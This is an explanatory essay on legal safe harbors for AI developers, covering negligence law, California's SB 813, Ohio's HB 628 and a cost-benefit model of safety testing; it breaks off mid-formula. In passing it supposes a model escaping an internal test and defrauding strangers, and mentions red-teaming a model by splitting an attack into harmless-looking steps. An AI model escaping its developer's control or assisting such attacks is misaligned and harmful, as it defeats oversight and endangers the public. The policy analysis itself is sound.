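# Safe harbors and the risk that AI safety testing stops at the legal minimum

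## Negligence, safe harbors, and the difference between a floor and a ceiling

A safe harbor is a rule that protects a party from some or all legal liability if it meets stated conditions. Some recent US bills would offer one to artificial intelligence (AI) developers. A developer that passes defined tests, obtains a certificate or publishes safety reports would face fewer lawsuits, or none, when its system harms someone. Supporters want developers to have a predictable standard and a reason to submit to outside checks. Critics expect developers to do what the safe harbor requires and no more.

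Suppose a developer is about to release a new model. It has passed every test on the list required for legal protection, and it has money left for one that is not on the list. For $2 million, outside specialists would spend six weeks trying to get the model to help them break into a power company's network by splitting the request into small steps that each look harmless. The developer asks its lawyer whether running this test would benefit it legally. The answer depends on how a court would treat the list if someone later used the model for such an attack, and under a safe harbor it can be the opposite of the answer under ordinary US law.

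Safety tests differ in what they look for. Testers run dangerous-capability evaluations to learn the worst a model can do. They set it tasks such as finding and exploiting a software flaw, or probe how far it could help someone build a biological weapon, and may compare its performance with that of human experts. In red-teaming, people (and increasingly other AI models) play the attacker and search for inputs that make the system misbehave. Safeguard tests measure how well a model's protections, such as its training to refuse harmful requests or the filters that screen its answers, hold up under such attacks. By 2024, several companies had begun to evaluate their models for dangerous capabilities and install safeguards against misuse (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, 2024). Testing reduces risk only if the developer acts on the results by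 repairing the model, restricting access to it or delaying its release.

### Negligence and the standard of care

A person harmed by an AI system can sue in tort, the branch of civil law under which victims claim compensation for wrongful injury. The most general claim is negligence, which makes a party liable for harm it causes by failing to take the care a reasonable person would take, known as the standard of care. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan (2026) argues that tort law will largely govern the most advanced AI systems as long as advance regulation remains weak, and defends negligence as the main basis for liability.

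What is reasonable depends chiefly on how likely the harm was, how severe it would foreseeably be, and how burdensome the precaution. The judge Learned Hand put these factors into an inequality in 1947, in a case that Open Casebook's *Breach of Duty*, a chapter of teaching materials, reprints. A barge had broken loose and sunk in New York harbor with its cargo of flour, some twenty-one hours after its attendant went ashore. Let B stand for the burden of a precaution, P for the probability of the accident that the precaution would prevent, and L for the loss. Leaving the precaution out is negligent if

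B < P × L.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the six-week test would reduce the chance of an attack causing $3 billion in damage by 0.2 percentage points. P × L is then $6 million, three times the cost of the test, and a developer that skips it has been careless.

Juries rarely see figures like these. In a 1987 case about an assault in a hotel, also in the Open Casebook chapter, Judge Richard Posner expected juries to go on making rough judgments for many years. The appeals court upheld a verdict for the hotel, partly because the guest's lawyer hadn't shown what better locks would cost or that they would have kept the intruder out, since the door was unlocked. A victim of the attack on the power company would similarly have to persuade the jury that a reasonable developer would have run the missing test and that the test would have exposed the weakness in time.

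Although a lawsuit comes after the harm, the prospect of damages or an expensive settlement gives a company a reason to take precautions beforehand. Precautions make harm less likely, van der Merwe and colleagues explain, and if harm occurs anyway, they make a court less likely to find the company careless. In one of their hypothetical cases, which resembles the example above, a company releases a system without carefully evaluating its potential for misuse, and within months a criminal uses it to write a computer worm that causes millions of dollars of damage. They think it plausible that the company would be liable under existing law. Liability is far from certain, though, because a court may decide that the criminal's act was unforeseeable, or decline for policy reasons to hold a developer responsible for it. Judges have also decided few cases on general-purpose models so far, and the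 first major batch of such suits has only recently reached the courts, according to Ramakrishnan.

There are other reasons not to overestimate the pressure from liability. A company cannot pay out more than it owns, so the largest disasters deter it no more than smaller ones that would still bankrupt it. The victim of a theft may never learn that the thief had help from an AI system, let alone which one. A claim can take years or even decades to reach a final judgment.

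Negligence law can also discourage testing. A developer that looks for a danger creates a record of what it found, and the injured party can put that record before a jury. Ramakrishnan therefore expects the threat of liability to deter developers from investigating and disclosing poorly understood risks, which he finds especially troubling because society relies on developers to discover them. Even without a safe harbor, the lawyer in the example has an argument against the six-week test, because if the specialists find the weakness and the company releases the model anyway, their report will be the plaintiff's strongest evidence. A safe harbor should be compared with the imperfect pressure of ordinary liability, which does not reward every additional test.

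### What a company proves by obeying a regulation

If a regulator made the list of tests compulsory and the legislature said nothing about protection from lawsuits, US courts would treat violating the list very differently from complying with it.

Under the *Restatement (3d) on Torts* (2010), the American Law Institute's influential summary of the case law, a person is negligent if he violates, without excuse, a statute designed to protect people like the victim from the type of accident that occurred. The excuses are narrow. They cover, for example, someone who took reasonable care in trying to comply or was misled by a confusingly presented requirement.

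Under §288C of the earlier Restatement (Second) of Torts, a court may still find a company that met its legal requirements negligent if a reasonable person would have taken additional precautions. In *Soft Regulators, Tough Judges* (2007), the legal economists De Geest and Dari-Mattiacci illustrate the rule with a regulation that requires 40 units of precaution. An injurer who took 39 is automatically negligent, but one who took 40 may be negligent too, because the court may decide that due care required 50. The paper reports a similar outcome in most European legal systems.

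A company can still use compliance in court as evidence that it behaved reasonably. In late 2023, Pennsylvania's supreme court ruled such evidence inadmissible in products liability cases, but Wittlin's *Evidence of Compliance* notes that this puts the state in a small minority.

Courts take a similar view of industry custom, which matters for AI because companies have worked out many of their testing practices among themselves. The classic authority is the Second Circuit's *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), another opinion by Learned Hand. Two tugs were towing coal barges up the Atlantic coast in March 1928 when two of the barges sank in a gale. Radio forecasts would have sent prudent masters into shelter, but neither tug had a working receiver. The tug owner could point out that only one line in the trade supplied them. Hand answered that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new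 devices, and that courts must ultimately decide what care requires. A good receiver was cheap and reliable, so the tugs were at fault. The court treated a federal statute about radio on ships as irrelevant because it prescribed transmitters for calling for help, not receivers for getting forecasts. By the same reasoning, a developer could not defend itself just by showing that no competitor runs the six-week test, or that it had passed a compulsory test for some other danger.

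In the products liability debates of the 1970s and 1980s, reformers made a serious case for giving regulators' standards more weight. They argued that expert agencies are better placed than juries to decide how much safety is enough, that modern regulations demand reasonable conduct and go well beyond the bare minimum, and that manufacturers need to know in advance what courts will require. Schwartz (1988) examined and rejected their proposals in *The Role of Federal Safety Regulations in Products Liability Actions*, replying that industry controls much of the information agencies rely on and that standards go out of date. Obsolescence seems the more pressing objection for AI, where a list of tests may describe last year's models. But the reformers' point about expertise is also stronger for AI, since a jury would have to judge a highly technical choice between tests.

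### Floors and ceilings

A floor is a legal minimum that still leaves a developer legal reason to do more. A ceiling is a requirement beyond which a developer has no legal reason to go. The same list of tests can be either, depending on the legal consequences the legislature attaches to completing it. In De Geest and Dari-Mattiacci's example, the official standard is 40. Under the ordinary rule this is a floor, because a company at 40 can still lose in court and so has reason to move towards 50. If the legislature adds a full compliance defense, under which a company that met the standard is not liable, 40 becomes a ceiling, because moving to 50 still costs money but no longer saves any in damages.

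A safe harbor can give a developer stronger or weaker protection. Immunity bars the claim. An affirmative defense allows the suit to begin, but the developer wins if it proves that it met the conditions. Under a rebuttable presumption, the court assumes that the developer took due care unless the injured party overturns that assumption with evidence. The Utah statute in *Slisze v. Stanley-Bostitch* creates this kind of presumption, that products are free of defects if they conform to government standards. If compliance is only evidence, the jury weighs it with the other facts, as under the ordinary rule.

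Only complete protection produces a ceiling, and presumptions vary a good deal in strength. Under one proposal that Schwartz describes, a plaintiff had to show by "clear and convincing" evidence that the regulatory standard itself was inadequate. A developer under that rule might reasonably bet that nobody will meet the burden. A milder Kansas statute let the plaintiff win by proving that a reasonably prudent seller could and would have taken additional precautions. Under that statute, the six-week test keeps most of its legal value, because a plaintiff would point to its absence.

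A ceiling removes a reason to do more, but it does not forbid doing more. The developer may still run the six-week test because it fears for its reputation, because a large customer insists, or because its staff do not want to help anyone black out a city. It may also have legal reasons to run the test if the safe harbor covers only some kinds of claim or applies in only one state. Whether these motives are strong enough is an empirical question.

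Ordinary negligence also has a stopping point. Once a company has reached 50 in the example, it is not negligent, and further precautions do not help it in a negligence suit. Unlike with a safe harbor, a court sets this limit after the event, on the facts of the case, so the company has to guess where it lies and keep up as better precautions appear. Strict liability (liability without having to prove carelessness) has no such point, which is why van der Merwe and colleagues say it provides an especially clear incentive to go beyond regulation.

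If a safe harbor is optional, the qualifying requirement is not fully a floor, because a developer can decline the safe harbor and risk liability under negligence law. The requirement is still a ceiling for a developer that accepts and receives complete protection.

### Three worries, and what each assumes

Critics of AI safe harbors usually complain that they encourage box-ticking. This complaint combines three predictions, and each needs its own evidence.

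Critics predict that developers will stop at the minimum. Van der Merwe and colleagues argue more cautiously that conditional protection tends to weaken the incentive to exceed the requirements, and could "ossify" safety practices in a field where safety is still poorly understood. The premise is that fear of liability now leads developers to do useful testing beyond the qualifying requirement, and that other motives would not replace that fear. Protection reduces safety only slightly if developers ignore distant lawsuits, if they would run the extra tests anyway for commercial reasons, or if the requirement already covers everything a reasonable developer would do.

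The prediction about lenient certifiers does not depend on how demanding the list is, so a strict list is no safeguard against certifier shopping, which means choosing a certifier because it is likely to pass you. A certifier is a private body that tests or audits a developer and issues the certificate on which protection depends. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) reports a California law that creates a framework for such bodies, called independent verification organizations. Two certifiers could apply the same list, but one might accept a weekend of red-teaming while the other insists on three months. Certifier shopping is a danger if developers can choose freely, can tell beforehand who is lenient, and receive the same protection from either certificate, and if the state fails to detect and remove the lenient certifier. A weak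 list can do damage even without these conditions.

Critics also fear that developers will document risks instead of reducing them. This would be symbolic compliance, in which policies and records show obedience to a rule without changing the conduct it targets. The Future Society, a nonprofit, warned the US agency NTIA of "liability-washing", in which companies commission external audits to evade liability, and NTIA's *Liability Rules and Standards* (2024) quotes the warning. This can happen only if a court or agency grants protection on the basis of paperwork, without examining what the developer did about the risks described there.

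Defenders of safe harbors can reasonably reply that ordinary negligence law gives developers a motive not to write down what they find, so a rule that rewards honest records might reveal dangers that would otherwise stay hidden. Van der Merwe and colleagues themselves suggest that legislatures could require companies to investigate and document risks, or specify that doing so counts as evidence of care. In the example, such a rule would let the developer commission the six-week test with less fear of the report, though the developer would still have to fix the model.

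## AI bills that offer protection for tests, certificates or published reports

Several American proposals for an AI safe harbor come from the same small group. Fathom, an organization that promotes private certification of AI systems, sponsored a bill in California and testified for one in Ohio. The policy writer Dean Ball was a fellow there in April 2025, when he published a long argument for giving legal protection in exchange for certification. The proposals differ widely in how much protection they offer, and California's bill changed so much in the legislature that the version the governor signed offers none.

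### Ball's proposal

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that a government commission should license private certifiers. Each certifier would write its own safety and security standards and audit developers against them once a year. Developers could choose whether to join. A certified developer would receive a safe harbor from all tort liability for harm that other people cause by misusing its models.

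Ball deliberately limits the protection. It does not cover a developer whose conduct was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent (careless to an extreme degree). It also does not cover the developer's own use of a model, so a company whose model escaped from an internal test and began defrauding strangers could still be sued. Developers also remain open to claims under statutes such as civil rights and consumer protection laws. A certifier can withdraw a developer's certificate. If the commission finds a certifier negligent, it can revoke the certifier's license, which ends the protection of every developer holding that certifier's certificate. Ball intends this power to stop developers from flocking to the most lenient certifier.

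He accepts that tort law already applies to AI developers and expects it to work reasonably well for many harms, but he objects to making developers liable for what their customers do. He argues that AI is a platform technology like electricity or the telephone, and that the victims of a telephone fraud cannot sue the phone company. He thinks the case for protection is even stronger for AI, because liability depends on which harms were foreseeable, and almost anything people do with intelligence is foreseeable to a company that sells it. He imagines a world of apes in which someone finds a spring whose water gives the drinker a human mind. He says there would not be a "cognition industry for very long" if the spring's owner were liable for everything the drinkers later did.

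The spring example is a better argument against strict liability than against negligence. A developer that ran sensible tests and fixed the problems they revealed would have a defense to a negligence claim even if the misuse was foreseeable. The telephone comparison is also imperfect, because AI developers train their models to refuse harmful requests and a phone company can hardly do the same with its lines. Ball also acknowledges that many of the platform industries protected from lawsuits are among the most heavily regulated in the country. Those industries must follow compulsory rules, whereas his certificates are optional.

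Ball's practical complaints about the courts are harder to dismiss. Without new legislation, judges and juries with no special knowledge of AI would set the first real standards, in whatever order cases reached them. He fears that one bad ruling could set American developers back by months in their competition with China. Plaintiffs also tend to sue the richest company involved. His example is Manus, an AI agent that a Chinese startup built on models from Alibaba and the American developer Anthropic. If the agent hurt someone, Anthropic would be the easiest target, however little it had contributed to the harm. Most tort cases are dismissed or settled and leave no precedent. Only about half of the money courts award reaches victims, compared with an estimated 85 percent under the federal program for vaccine injuries.

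These are good reasons to want a clear standard from people who understand the technology, but weaker reasons to make it conclusive, since a court could get much of the same expert guidance by treating a certificate as evidence. Ball also offers two milder versions. In one, the full shield would apply only below some threshold, such as $500 million in property damage, with a rebuttable presumption or no protection above it. In the other, a rebuttable presumption would replace the shield entirely, though he expects that some companies would then decline to join.

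In its full form, the proposal would largely remove the legal reason to run the six-week test for attacks on a power company, because such an attack is misuse by a customer, which the shield covers. A certified developer that skipped the test would be liable only if the omission was reckless or grossly negligent, and a jury might well hesitate to find that if no certifier had asked for the test. The developer would still have a legal reason to look for ways its models could escape from its own laboratories. It would also have to prepare for whatever the certifier asked at the next annual audit. Ball hopes that competition will lead certifiers to invent better methods, including automated tests and continuous monitoring by AI agents. If they did, the level of testing at which developers might stop would rise over time.

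### California's SB 813: from a shield to a piece of evidence

SB 813 began in February 2025 as a bill about how long occupational therapists must keep client records, according to the bill texts in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). On 26 March its author, State Senator Jerry McNerney, replaced the contents with a proposal for the state's attorney general to designate private certifiers, then called multistakeholder regulatory organizations. These would certify that developers exercised "heightened care" and followed best practices for preventing injury and property damage.

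In return, anyone sued for personal injury or property damage over a certified model or application would have an affirmative defense, except in cases of intentional misconduct. The defense went well beyond Ball's proposal because it covered harm from a system's own malfunctions as well as from misuse, and it protected even reckless defendants.

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025), a staff analysis for a hearing on 29 April, severely criticized this version. In the staff's hypothetical example, a company buys certified driving software for its fleet, notices serious safety problems and sends the cars out anyway. If a car then killed a pedestrian, the family could sue neither the company nor the developer. Staff added that companies using certified systems would have a reason not to look for dangers, because what they learned might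 later help prove they had caused harm intentionally.

In the analysis, staff made the same point about developers, writing that once certified they would have "little economic reason to continuously assess emerging risks" or to take safety measures beyond the certifier's minimum. SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024 and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed, would have required developers of powerful models to adopt safeguards against critical harms. Staff wrote that SB 1047 would have set a floor, while SB 813 was "setting a ceiling".

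The staff were right about the legal incentive. If a defense fails only against intentional misconduct, a certified developer has almost no reason to fear a suit over a careless omission. But the staff reasoned from the general purpose of negligence law and cited no industry in which companies had cut back on safety after receiving such protection. They also made the certificate sound more permanent than it was, since certifiers had to plan for checks after a model's release, decide which updates required a new certificate, and decertify models that fell short.

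A coalition of advocacy groups, including the Children's Advocacy Institute, found a weakness in that safeguard. The defense depended on whether the system was certified at the time of the injury, so a developer would stay protected while the certifier was still decertifying the system, and even while the attorney general was taking action against the certifier. The coalition gave the example of an armed AI drone that accidentally shoots down a passenger plane.

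The Consumer Attorneys of California, who represent injured people and have an interest in keeping lawsuits available, argued that the defense was unnecessary. They said a company could already tell the jury that it had met a certifier's standards if those standards were good, and that a victim should not lose the case because of poor ones. This position applies the ordinary rule on regulatory compliance to a private certificate.

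McNerney answered that California needed strong, workable standards from independent experts "who can nimbly adapt to evolving technology", without tying developers up in red tape. A group of academics and civil society experts supported him, writing that it is hard for traditional agencies to regulate AI because nobody can forecast what it will be able to do or when. The bill's findings, reproduced by CalMatters, declared that reducing the risk of litigation encourages investment and promotes heightened care, and that certified companies would gain a market advantage, which would start a "race to the top".

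In effect, the supporters disputed that the qualifying requirement would be a minimum. If certifiers required the best current practice and kept raising their standards, a developer that did only what was required would still be doing a great deal. This is a serious answer to the charge of box-ticking, but it does not explain why a developer would pay for a useful test that its certifier had not thought of. The committee's staff doubted that any certification process could anticipate every risk of complex AI systems.

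The California Chamber of Commerce and the technology trade group TechNet opposed the bill. They complained that it left important terms undefined and excluded companies from the bodies that would judge them.

McNerney agreed to replace the affirmative defense. In the version of 1 May 2025, certification instead created a rebuttable presumption that the developer had exercised reasonable care, and companies that only used certified systems no longer had any special protection. The presumption was weak, because a plaintiff could overcome it with admissible evidence that the court found contrary to it. In a suit over the attack on the power company, a security expert might testify that careful developers run tests like the six-week one, and that could well have been enough to send the question of care back to the jury. A certified developer would therefore still have had most of its ordinary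 legal reason to run the test.

LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026) records that a Senate committee held the bill in May 2025 and that McNerney amended it again in January 2026. The new text dropped the presumption and had a state commission designate the certifiers, now called independent verification organizations (IVOs). TechNet still opposed the bill, arguing in part that it now lacked "clear incentives".

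In the summer of 2026 the bill had two levels of standards, one for the minimum needed to comply with state law and one for systems that substantially exceeded it. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, liked the higher level because it would give developers who did more a credible way to show it. The two levels were gone by the end of August. A sentence that the Assembly's privacy committee added in July is now the law's main provision on lawsuits.

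Newsom signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026. The final text, reprinted in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), applies to suits alleging that someone caused harm by developing, modifying or using an AI system. In such a suit, the fact that an auditor has performed an audit under an identified standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". The law does not require anyone to undergo an audit. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, an announcement from the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, calls the framework voluntary and says it takes effect on 1 January. The state's Government Operations Agency has until the start of 2028 to decide how it will choose IVOs. IVOs may charge the developers they assess, as long as the fee does not depend on the result.

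The signed law therefore sets no ceiling on testing. A developer can tell the jury about its audit, and the plaintiff can reply that the audit never tried splitting an attack into harmless-looking steps. The clause may even push companies to do more. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, opposed the final bill partly because it feared that voluntary audits would become "a de facto expectation" in court. Under the law, failing to meet a standard cannot create liability on its own, but a plaintiff can still mention the failure along with other evidence. The Alliance also complained, with better reason, that the bill leaves "identified standards" undefined, so courts will have to work out which audits the clause covers.

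Anthropic supported the final bill even though it offered developers no protection. Endorsing a voluntary scheme commits a company to little, so this is only weak evidence that developers will submit to outside evaluation without protection. Anthropic has also asked for more than the law requires. In June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory testing of the most powerful models by qualified third parties, and the company published a framework in which independent evaluators would review developers' risk reports.

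### Ohio's HB 628: protection one risk at a time

Ohio's bill kept the kind of protection that California abandoned, but tied it to specific risks. Under the Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 628*, the attorney general would license IVOs to verify that AI systems had reduced specified risks to an acceptable level. An applicant would have to define that level for each risk and propose measurable targets. If its plan was adequate for only some risks, its license would cover only those. Verification would be voluntary, as Maisva notes in *H.B. 628 Bill Analysis* (2026), a summary for Ohio's legislators.

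Verification would create a rebuttable presumption against liability for personal injury and property damage. The presumption would apply only if the certificate was in force when the injury occurred and the injury arose from a risk that the IVO was licensed to verify and had verified for that system. If the license covered only one part of the market, the system would also have to belong to that part. For example, a developer whose certificate covered only biological weapons risks would not get the presumption if someone used its model to cause a blackout in a city.

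Where the presumption applies, it is hard to overcome. The injured party must show that the defendant did at least one of six things:

- engaged in intentional, willful or reckless misconduct;
- obtained the verification through material misrepresentations or omissions;
- failed to adhere to what it had told the IVO;
- failed to meet a condition on which the verification expressly depended;
- failed to disclose new risks, known shortcomings in its safeguards, material changes in the system's risks or anything else that the IVO required it to disclose;
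- failed to carry out corrective action that the IVO had prescribed.

The injured party must also show that this conduct was a proximate cause of the injury, meaning a cause close enough for the law to hold the defendant responsible. The party must prove all of this by "clear and convincing evidence", a higher standard than in most civil cases, where the plaintiff need only show that a claim is more likely true than not.

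The list does not include ordinary carelessness. Suppose the victim of the attack on the power company proves conclusively that the six-week test was cheap, that every competitor ran it and that it would have exposed the weakness in time. If the developer held a certificate for cyberattack risks, the victim would still lose without proof of one of the six kinds of misconduct. Both bills call their presumptions "rebuttable", but California's presumption of May 2025 was that the developer had taken reasonable care, so evidence of carelessness could defeat it. Ohio's HB 628 presumes that the developer is not liable, and carelessness alone does not rebut that. The bill would therefore set something very close to a ceiling on what the law requires of a developer for each verified risk.

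A developer would still have several legal reasons to keep working on safety. It would remain fully liable for risks outside its certificate. It would also have to cooperate with the IVO's continuing monitoring, report new dangers, and correct those the IVO told it to. These duties could achieve less if a developer avoided looking for new dangers and so had none to report.

The requirement could also change quickly, because an IVO could update its tests as soon as it notified the attorney general, who would then have six months to reject the change. The bill directs the attorney general to revoke an IVO's license if its methods become obsolete, or if a system it verified causes a material harm of the kind the IVO was meant to prevent, although the attorney general may first give it a chance to fix the problem. Revoking the license after an accident would not help the people already hurt,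 because the presumption depends on the system's status on the day of the injury.

The Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 628* (2026), the bill's page on the legislature's website, lists two committee hearings in March 2026. Fathom testified in favor, as did Gillian Hadfield, a scholar at Johns Hopkins University. Ball names a paper by Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, as one of the largest inspirations for his own proposal. The paper's central idea is that licensed private regulators should compete for the companies they regulate. On 9 November, Trau reported in *Ohio likely won't pass AI regulations before year ends* (2026) that lawmakers of both parties were still trying to pass some AI rules before their December deadline but were unlikely to succeed.

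### Illinois's SB 3444: protection for publishing documents

Illinois's SB 3444, which OpenAI supported, would have required less of developers. It would have protected a developer that published safety documents and did not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly.

The bill would have removed liability for ordinary negligence, which lies between reasonable care and recklessness. A developer is generally reckless only if it knew of a serious risk and went ahead anyway. A developer that never thought of testing for attacks carried out in small steps would be careless at most, while one that ran the six-week test, saw the model help the specialists break in, and released it unchanged would be much closer to recklessness. A developer could therefore be safer in court if it did not know what its model could do. Negligence law already discourages testing, and the bill would have discouraged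 it further.

A practical argument for starting with documents is that a legislature cannot sensibly demand certificates if hardly anyone is competent to issue them. In a letter about another California bill, which CalMatters reproduces, the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and other trade groups described the AI auditing field as "virtually non-existent". Developers can publish documents now, and outsiders can criticize them. That is a reason to require publication, but it does not show that publication should excuse a company from the consequences of carelessness, particularly if no one has to check whether the documents are accurate or the safeguards work.

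SB 315, which the Illinois legislature passed in 2026, requires AI developers to publish safety documents, but the California Assembly analysis of SB 813 mentions no protection from lawsuits in return. According to that analysis, SB 315 applies to developers of large models with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, follow it, and hire outside auditors every year to check that they comply with the law. The auditors have access to the materials they need, and the developers must publish summaries of the findings. OpenAI and Anthropic publicly supported the bill, and Governor JB Pritzker had signaled by June that he would sign it.

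### The position in the states and in Congress

The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) records growing demands for outside assessment during 2026. But the measures that advanced furthest in California and Illinois did not offer developers legal protection in exchange for it. Other states have begun their own experiments. In a letter opposing SB 813, TechNet listed a Connecticut pilot program, SB 5, alongside Ohio's bill, and warned that developers working across state lines might face conflicting best practices.

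A state's shield also has limited reach, because most tort law is state law and a shield in Ohio would not necessarily protect a developer from a suit in another state. A company that sells its model nationwide would therefore still have some legal reason to run the six-week test even if Ohio passed HB 628 unchanged. A federal shield could remove that reason in every state. Ball would prefer a federal law because it would give developers a single standard instead of differing state rules.

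The federal proposals of 2026 took other directions. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. According to the Assembly analysis, it would require large developers to hire a federally licensed IVO twice a year. The IVO would check compliance and judge whether the developer's policies and safeguards were adequate, and the licensing agency could refer problems to the attorney general for enforcement. The analysis mentions no liability shield. Lawmakers have less need for one when verification is compulsory, because they do not have to persuade developers to join.

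The same draft would have stopped states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Whether an injured person could still bring an ordinary negligence claim would depend on how courts read that phrase.

Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes draft legislation, proposed by a House Democrat in October, that would do the opposite of a safe harbor by making it easier for people harmed by AI systems to sue developers for damages. Congress had enacted neither draft by early December 2026.

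## How protection at a fixed requirement changes a developer's choice

Whether a safe harbor makes an AI system more or less dangerous depends on what its developer would have done without one. Protection cannot discourage precautions the developer was never going to take, and it may persuade a careless developer to take a few it would otherwise have skipped. An invented example shows which developers would do less and which would do more.

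### Four levels of safety

Suppose a model could cause one kind of accident, which would do $1 billion of harm to people who have no dealings with the developer. The developer can choose one of four levels of safety.

| Level | Cost of precautions | Chance of an accident | Expected harm | Total expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0m | 4% | $40m | $40m |
| 1 | $5m | 2% | $20m | $25m |
| 2 | $10m | 1% | $10m | $20m |
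| 3 | $15m | 0.7% | $7m | $22m |

Level 2 is best for society because it has the lowest total of cost and expected harm. Moving from level 1 to level 2 costs $5 million and prevents $10 million of expected harm. Moving from level 2 to level 3 costs another $5 million but prevents only $3 million more.

The developer looks at its own costs. Let r be the share of any harm that it expects to pay for, however careful it has been. This is strict liability, and if it worked perfectly r would be 1. But victims may not sue and companies may be unable to pay, as Shavell (1983) points out in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*. A developer that expected to face only 60 percent of the claims it deserved, and to have enough money for half of what it then owed, would have an r of 0.3. In millions of dollars, the developer's expected costs are:

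- 40r at level 0;
- 5 + 20r at level 1;
- 10 + 10r at level 2;
- 15 + 7r at level 3.

The developer chooses the cheapest level, which is level 0 if r is below 0.25, level 1 if r is between 0.25 and 0.5, and level 2 if r is above 0.5. Level 3 is never worthwhile, since it would save the developer at most $3 million in damages.

Now suppose the legislature grants full immunity to any developer that reaches level 1. The total cost of level 1 is then $5 million. Level 2 still costs $10 million but no longer saves anything in damages, so developers have no legal reason to choose it. Level 1 is cheaper than staying at level 0 and risking a lawsuit when 40r is more than 5, or when r is above 0.125.

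A developer whose r was above 0.5 drops from level 2 to level 1, which doubles the chance of an accident and raises the total expected cost to society by $5 million. A developer between 0.25 and 0.5 stays at level 1, so safety does not change, but its victims lose their compensation. A developer between 0.125 and 0.25 moves up from level 0 to level 1, which halves the chance of an accident and saves society $15 million. A developer below 0.125 ignores the offer of protection.

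The critics' prediction is therefore right about developers that take liability seriously and wrong about those that mostly expect to escape it. In this example, the gain from one careless developer is three times the loss from one careful developer, so a shield could reduce total costs even if it led more developers to test less than to test more. That ratio comes from invented numbers, and the size of r in practice is an empirical question.

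The example also shows how much a legislature can require in return for immunity. A developer will not pay more for immunity than it expects to save. A developer with an r of 0.2 expects liability to cost $8 million, so it would accept immunity at level 1 but not at level 2. For a developer with an r of 0.6, the best choice without immunity costs $16 million, so it would spend $10 million to reach level 2 and be immune. In this example, immunity at level 2 would never lower safety, and it would move developers with an r between 0.25 and 0.5 from level 1 to level 2. A lenient requirement attracts developers that a strict one would not, but it also lets more careful developers stop at a lower level than they would otherwise choose.

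### When the developer pays only if it was careless

Under negligence law, a developer that has taken due care pays nothing for the harm it causes. Suppose courts set due care at level 2 and everyone knows it. Now r is the share of the harm that the developer expects to pay for if it falls short. Level 0 still costs 40r and level 1 still costs 5 + 20r, but level 2 costs $10 million whatever the value of r.

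All three levels cost $10 million each when r is 0.25. The developer chooses level 2 when r is higher and level 0 when r is lower. It never prefers level 1, because that level costs money and still leaves the developer open to lawsuits.

Immunity at level 1 lowers safety for more developers under this negligence rule than under strict liability, because it is the same as lowering due care from level 2 to level 1. It lowers safety for every developer with r above 0.25, whereas under strict liability it did so only for those with r above 0.5.

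The incentive to reach due care matters most when a company could not pay for the accident. In an example from Ramakrishnan, a developer with $5 billion in assets risks a catastrophe that would cost $200 billion. A basic safety program costs $10 million and leaves a 1 percent chance of the catastrophe, while an advanced program costs $50 million and leaves a 0.5 percent chance. Because the developer cannot lose more than its $5 billion, under strict liability the advanced program costs an extra $40 million but reduces its expected loss by only $25 million. If a court would accept the advanced program as reasonable care, the developer avoids the entire $50 million expected loss it would face under the basic program, so the upgrade is worth the extra $40 million.

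Ramakrishnan adds a comprehensive program, which costs $200 million and leaves a 0.1 percent chance of an accident. He thinks negligence liability would also give the developer a significant incentive to adopt this program. On his figures, that incentive would be too weak, because the developer could buy the basic program and accept the risk of bankruptcy for an expected total of $60 million. Yet society would gain from the comprehensive program, which prevents $800 million more in expected harm than the advanced one and costs $150 million more. For accidents on this scale, a safe harbor with a demanding requirement would not help either, because the developer would decline it.

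Negligence law creates this extra incentive only if a careless developer must pay for the whole accident. In *Legal Error*, a survey of the theory, Warren Schwartz (1998) uses an example from the legal scholar Marcel Kahan to explain a disagreement on this point. A cricket ground should have a fence ten feet high, but a court wrongly requires eleven. If the owner builds a ten-foot fence and a ball flies over at twenty feet, the required fence would not have stopped it either, so it seems reasonable that the owner should not pay. The owner is then liable only for the few balls that pass between ten and eleven feet.

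Under this rule, a developer at level 1 would pay only for the harm that level 2 would have prevented. Its expected cost would be 5 + 10r at level 1 and 30r at level 0. The developer would choose level 1 when r was between 0.25 and 0.5, as it would under strict liability. Immunity at level 1 would lower safety only when r was above 0.5.

It is unclear which rule courts would follow for AI. A victim who complains about one missing test must show that the test would have exposed the weakness, which resembles the fence case. If the victim complains instead that the whole safety program was poor, nobody may be able to tell which accidents a better program would have prevented. Warren Schwartz suspects that when that question is too hard to answer, courts often make the careless party pay for all the harm.

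### When nobody knows what a court will require

Unlike the developer described so far, real AI developers do not know exactly what counts as due care. Defenders of safe harbors regard this uncertainty as one of the best reasons for having them.

Calfee and Craswell (1985), in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, showed that uncertainty about a legal standard gives a company reasons to take both less care and more. A careless company may escape liability, which weakens its reason to take care. But a company that has taken proper care may still lose in court, and a little more care makes that less likely. Avoiding liability altogether can be valuable enough that the company takes too much care.

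Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen (1987), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, put this in terms of precautions. Let x be the level of precaution, C(x) its cost, A(x) the expected harm and R(x) the chance that a court will find x insufficient. The company chooses x to minimize

C(x) + R(x)A(x).

One more unit of precaution raises C. It also reduces the harm for which the company may have to pay, which Kolstad and colleagues call the injury effect, and it reduces the chance of having to pay at all, which they call the liability effect. At the level that is best for society, x*, the change in the company's costs from one more unit is

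C′(x*)[1 − R(x*)] − A(x*)q(x*),

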